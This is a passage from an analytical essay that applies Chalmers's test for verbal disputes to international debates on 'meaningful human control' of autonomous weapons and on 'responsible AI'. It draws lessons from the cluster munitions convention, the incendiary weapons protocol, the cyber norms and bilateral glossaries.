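Most disputes are harder to sort out than this one because few people can define the words they use. Chalmers therefore suggests banning the disputed word and asking the parties to say what they disagree about without it. If they can state a real disagreement, and settling it would help settle the original one, the dispute was about more than language. Otherwise, it was probably verbal. He makes an exception for words so basic that nothing could replace them, as "good" might be in a language with no other moral term.

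Whether a dispute over human control is verbal depends on who is arguing. Two people can disagree about a sentence only because they use its words differently, while another two disagree about the substance, so there is no single answer for the whole debate. Chalmers also recommends banning a term's synonyms. For human control, the ban would have to include "judgment", "oversight", "supervision" and "involvement", because delegates would otherwise continue the same dispute using one of those words.

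They could still discuss concrete measures. The right-hand column below draws on positions that governments and organisations took between 2023 and 2026.

| Proposal without the banned words | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|
| Before launch, somebody limits the types of target, the area and the duration | Very little about the principle, since Russia, France and the Pentagon's reviewers all refer to such limits. How wide the limits may be, and who sets them |
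| Somebody can switch the weapon off, or it disables itself | Whether a device that disables itself is enough when nobody can intervene |
| A person assesses before the attack whether it would be lawful | How long before, and whether the person must assess each target or only a type of target |
| No autonomous weapon selects people as targets | The whole proposal |
| States write these measures into a treaty | The whole proposal |

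Some disagreements would disappear. Germany and Austria would not disagree about a munition whose geographical limit works throughout its flight. South Africa and Australia would only have to decide whether to require a time limit on a search, not whether to call it "control" or "judgment".

Chalmers handles such cases by giving each sense of a word its own numbered term. Suppose "control-1" means setting limits before launch and "control-2" means being able to intervene afterwards. When Turkey says that the September text does not require constant direct control, it is then denying that the text requires control-2 at every moment. Russia, France and the ICRC could agree with that, but Human Rights Watch would not, because it wants people to decide at the time of the attack.

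That disagreement is about facts as well as values. Someone who thinks a market can fill with people in five minutes will not trust an assessment made an hour earlier. Negotiators could study how quickly conditions change in towns, at sea and in deserts, and perhaps write different limits for each. They would still have to decide how much risk to bystanders is acceptable.

People can debate the proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people entirely without the word "control". The ICRC, which supports the ban, found it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also feared that armed groups and criminals would get hold of them.

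A government could accept everything the Geneva texts say about human control and still reject a ban on weapons that select people as targets. The Pentagon's directive, for example, allows such weapons if senior officials approve them. So delegates spent years refining the wording on control without getting any closer to agreement on a ban, even though fear of machines that choose whom to kill drew many people to the subject.

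In December 2016, Heather Roff applied something like Chalmers's test to "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate human judgment". In her article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she explains that American doctrine already distinguishes "positive" control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, from "negative" control, which prevents unauthorised use. Both depend on a commander's authority, including the authority to delegate certain tasks. She concludes that the two phrases mean much the same thing, and that the real difficulty is deciding what a commander may delegate.

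What a commander may delegate is a substantive question that people can discuss without using either phrase. They can ask, for example, whether a commander may delegate the choice between two radars, or between two men with rifles. Roff's article defers the question of those limits, so her comparison shows where the disagreement lies but does not reduce it.

### When the word itself matters

Chalmers acknowledges a limit to the test. In a law or a contract, people have to settle what a word means because something practical depends on it. A divorcing couple, for example, cannot stop using the word "property". OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon forbids some uses of its software where law or policy "requires human control". Whether a drone can use the software may one day depend on what "human control" means, and lawyers could not settle that question by banning the phrase.

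Chalmers notes that words like "torture" and "terrorism" also carry blame, and that it can matter a great deal whether a community applies them to an act. "Meaningful human control" similarly carries approval. An army that can truthfully use the phrase about its munitions will find it easier to sell them and to defend them in parliament. Campaigners therefore have a practical reason to care who may use the phrase, even where they agree with the army about how the munitions work.

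This helps to explain why Britain and the United States argue over the term "human control" although they want much the same measures. The difference would be merely verbal in conversation, but it might matter in a treaty, because a court or a rival could later read the term as a duty that goes beyond those measures. Given that risk, the American objection makes sense, even if one disagrees with it.

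### The same test for "responsible AI"

If people could not use the words "responsible", "ethical" and "trustworthy", most of the argument about responsible AI would split into separate questions about careful development, dependable software, lawful use and who is accountable for the outcome.

Hardly any government would oppose careful development, dependable software or lawful use. Roff says that in ten years she saw no state publicly reject a process of responsible innovation, development and deployment. That is true but shows little agreement, because one ministry may test a program for a year and another for a week. Governments divide more clearly over accountability for outcomes, which Britain asks for and the Pentagon dropped from its principles.

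Much of the dispute over Hegseth's redefinition seems to be about words, since the same correction to a biased tool can count as "equitable" in the old vocabulary and "truthful" in his. But his memorandum also raised two questions that officials, companies and soldiers could still argue about after the ban, without using the word "responsible". One is whether a supplier may forbid lawful uses of its software, and the other is how much testing an army should give up for speed.

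The test therefore leaves a few large disagreements about "human control", which the phrase had grouped together, and many smaller ones about "responsible AI". The single label "responsible AI" probably doesn't help anyone discuss those smaller disagreements.

### Cluster munitions: a placeholder that states replaced

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that scatters smaller bombs, and those that fail to explode can kill people for years. In November 2006, a few months after Israel fired huge numbers of them into southern Lebanon, the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to work outside the convention. In February 2007, 46 of them promised in Oslo to prohibit, by the end of 2008, those cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

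"Unacceptable harm" was a placeholder, much like "meaningful". Some governments thought all cluster munitions caused such harm, while others hoped to keep their own. Britain, for example, wanted to keep models whose bomblets were supposed to destroy themselves if they failed to explode. Both groups could join the talks because nobody had yet said which weapons the phrase covered.

On 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin, which defined the weapon. It bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, with a few exceptions. One covers weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Britain gave up its self-destructing models during the conference. The treaty took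 effect on 1 August 2010.

Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, who later ran Article 36, had been leading figures in the coalition that campaigned for this treaty. They had seen a vague adjective attract supporters before a conference replaced it with numbers, so it was reasonable to hope that "meaningful" would be replaced in the same way. The treaty's exception also covers some sensor-fused munitions, the kind of weapon that Article 36 used as a test case for human control in 2013.

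However, an inspector can count and weigh submunitions but can't tell from looking at a munition how well a commander understood the target area. States could set a maximum search time or area, but that would regulate how an army uses a weapon and not only what it owns. The states in Oslo also set themselves a deadline and went ahead without the governments most opposed to a ban, while the CCW gave its experts until 2028 and let every state keep its veto.

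Negotiating the Convention on Cluster Munitions outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also had a drawback, because the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined. In 2023 the United States began to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, which had not joined either, and in March 2025 Lithuania withdrew. The treaty's clear definition reduced disagreement among the states that accepted it and had much less effect on the others.

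### Incendiary weapons: a definition that left a gap

Precise wording can hide a disagreement too. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, which states adopted on 10 October 1980, defines them as weapons "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or to burn people. The definition excludes munitions with incidental incendiary effects, such as those that make smoke or light.

White phosphorus ignites in air and makes thick smoke, so armies use it to hide their troops. It also burns people to the bone. Shells filled with it are usually designed to make smoke, so most governments consider them outside the protocol's 1980 definition of incendiary weapons, regardless of the injuries they cause. In 2005 the Pentagon acknowledged that American troops had used white phosphorus as an incendiary weapon against fighters in Fallujah the year before. The United States did not join the protocol until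 2009. Human Rights Watch has asked states for years to define these weapons by their effects, but any amendment needs consensus, and the definition has not changed.

This case arose in the same forum that now deals with autonomous weapons, and it involved the same temptation to define a weapon by its maker's purpose. The GGE seems to have avoided that particular mistake, because its chair, in den Bosch, put on record that a system's purpose makes no difference. But this is a chair's remark about a non-binding text, and a future protocol could still define weapons by purpose.

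A definition would settle less for autonomous weapons than it did for incendiary weapons. When states negotiated the incendiary weapons protocol in 1980, they agreed fairly well on what fire does to people and argued about which munitions to restrict. A definition of autonomous weapons would only decide which machines the rules apply to, and states would still have to decide what the people in charge of those machines must do. The protocol therefore illustrates only one part of the problem, the risk that an early definition outlasts the compromise behind it.

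### "Responsible state behaviour" in cyberspace

The closest parallel to "responsible AI" is "responsible state behaviour" in cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for such behaviour, and that December the UN General Assembly called on all states to be guided by them. In the same month hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia denies involvement.

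One of the norms says that states should not use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure, such as power stations, "contrary to" their obligations under international law. A government can therefore still say that its operation was lawful. Two years earlier, a similar group had agreed that international law applies in cyberspace. When its successor tried in 2017 to say how the law on self-defence and armed conflict applies, Cuba and other governments objected, and the talks collapsed. Everyone had accepted the sentence "international law applies", but they disagreed about what it implied.

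The shared vocabulary still gave governments a common standard to cite when they accused one another. In May 2022 the European Union blamed Russia for an attack on a satellite network used in Ukraine and noted that Russia, like all UN members, had accepted expectations about responsible behaviour. In 2021 another group of experts did mention humanitarian law, though it called for further study of how the principles apply. That was modest progress for six years of work, and the accusations do not seem to have stopped the attacks.

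States that endorse texts on responsible military AI likewise make voluntary promises that no outside body checks. But all the major powers accepted the cyber norms, whereas neither China nor the United States endorsed the A Coruña text of 2026. The cyber norms also name things states should not do, such as attacking the emergency teams that repair computer networks. The declarations on military AI do not prohibit any weapon or use, so it is harder to accuse a state of breaking them.

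### Glossaries

Some misunderstandings are accidental, and people have tried to remove these directly. "Control" is risky to translate because the French *contrôle* and the Russian *kontrol'* can mean checking or monitoring, as in passport control, as well as having power over something. A delegate working in either language might hear a demand for supervision where an English speaker means command. It is unclear whether this has ever misled anyone in Geneva, where professional interpreters know the problem.

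In 2011 the EastWest Institute (an American research organisation) and an institute at Moscow State University published agreed definitions of 20 terms about conflict in cyberspace. The Russian experts considered "cyber" only one part of "information security", so the two sides had to agree on their subject before they could define a cyber attack. Two years later the American and Russian governments agreed to set up a hotline and exchange warnings about computer incidents. The glossary may have helped, but both governments had their own reasons to want a hotline, and the experts who wrote the definitions had no official authority.

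In 2015, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers published a glossary of nuclear terms, with China leading the work, in time for that year's conference on the treaty. The conference still failed because its members could not agree on a plan for talks about a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a dispute that no definition would have settled.

American and Chinese experts have done similar work on AI. In an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, they compared how each side understands key terms and released a glossary in 2024. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva that May, and in November the two presidents agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

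No public evidence links the glossary to either event. The nuclear agreement did not depend on a technical definition of AI, and the two governments had political reasons to show they could still agree on something. Better evidence would be a record of talks in which a delegation dropped an objection after learning what the other side meant by a word. None of these projects seems to have produced such a record.
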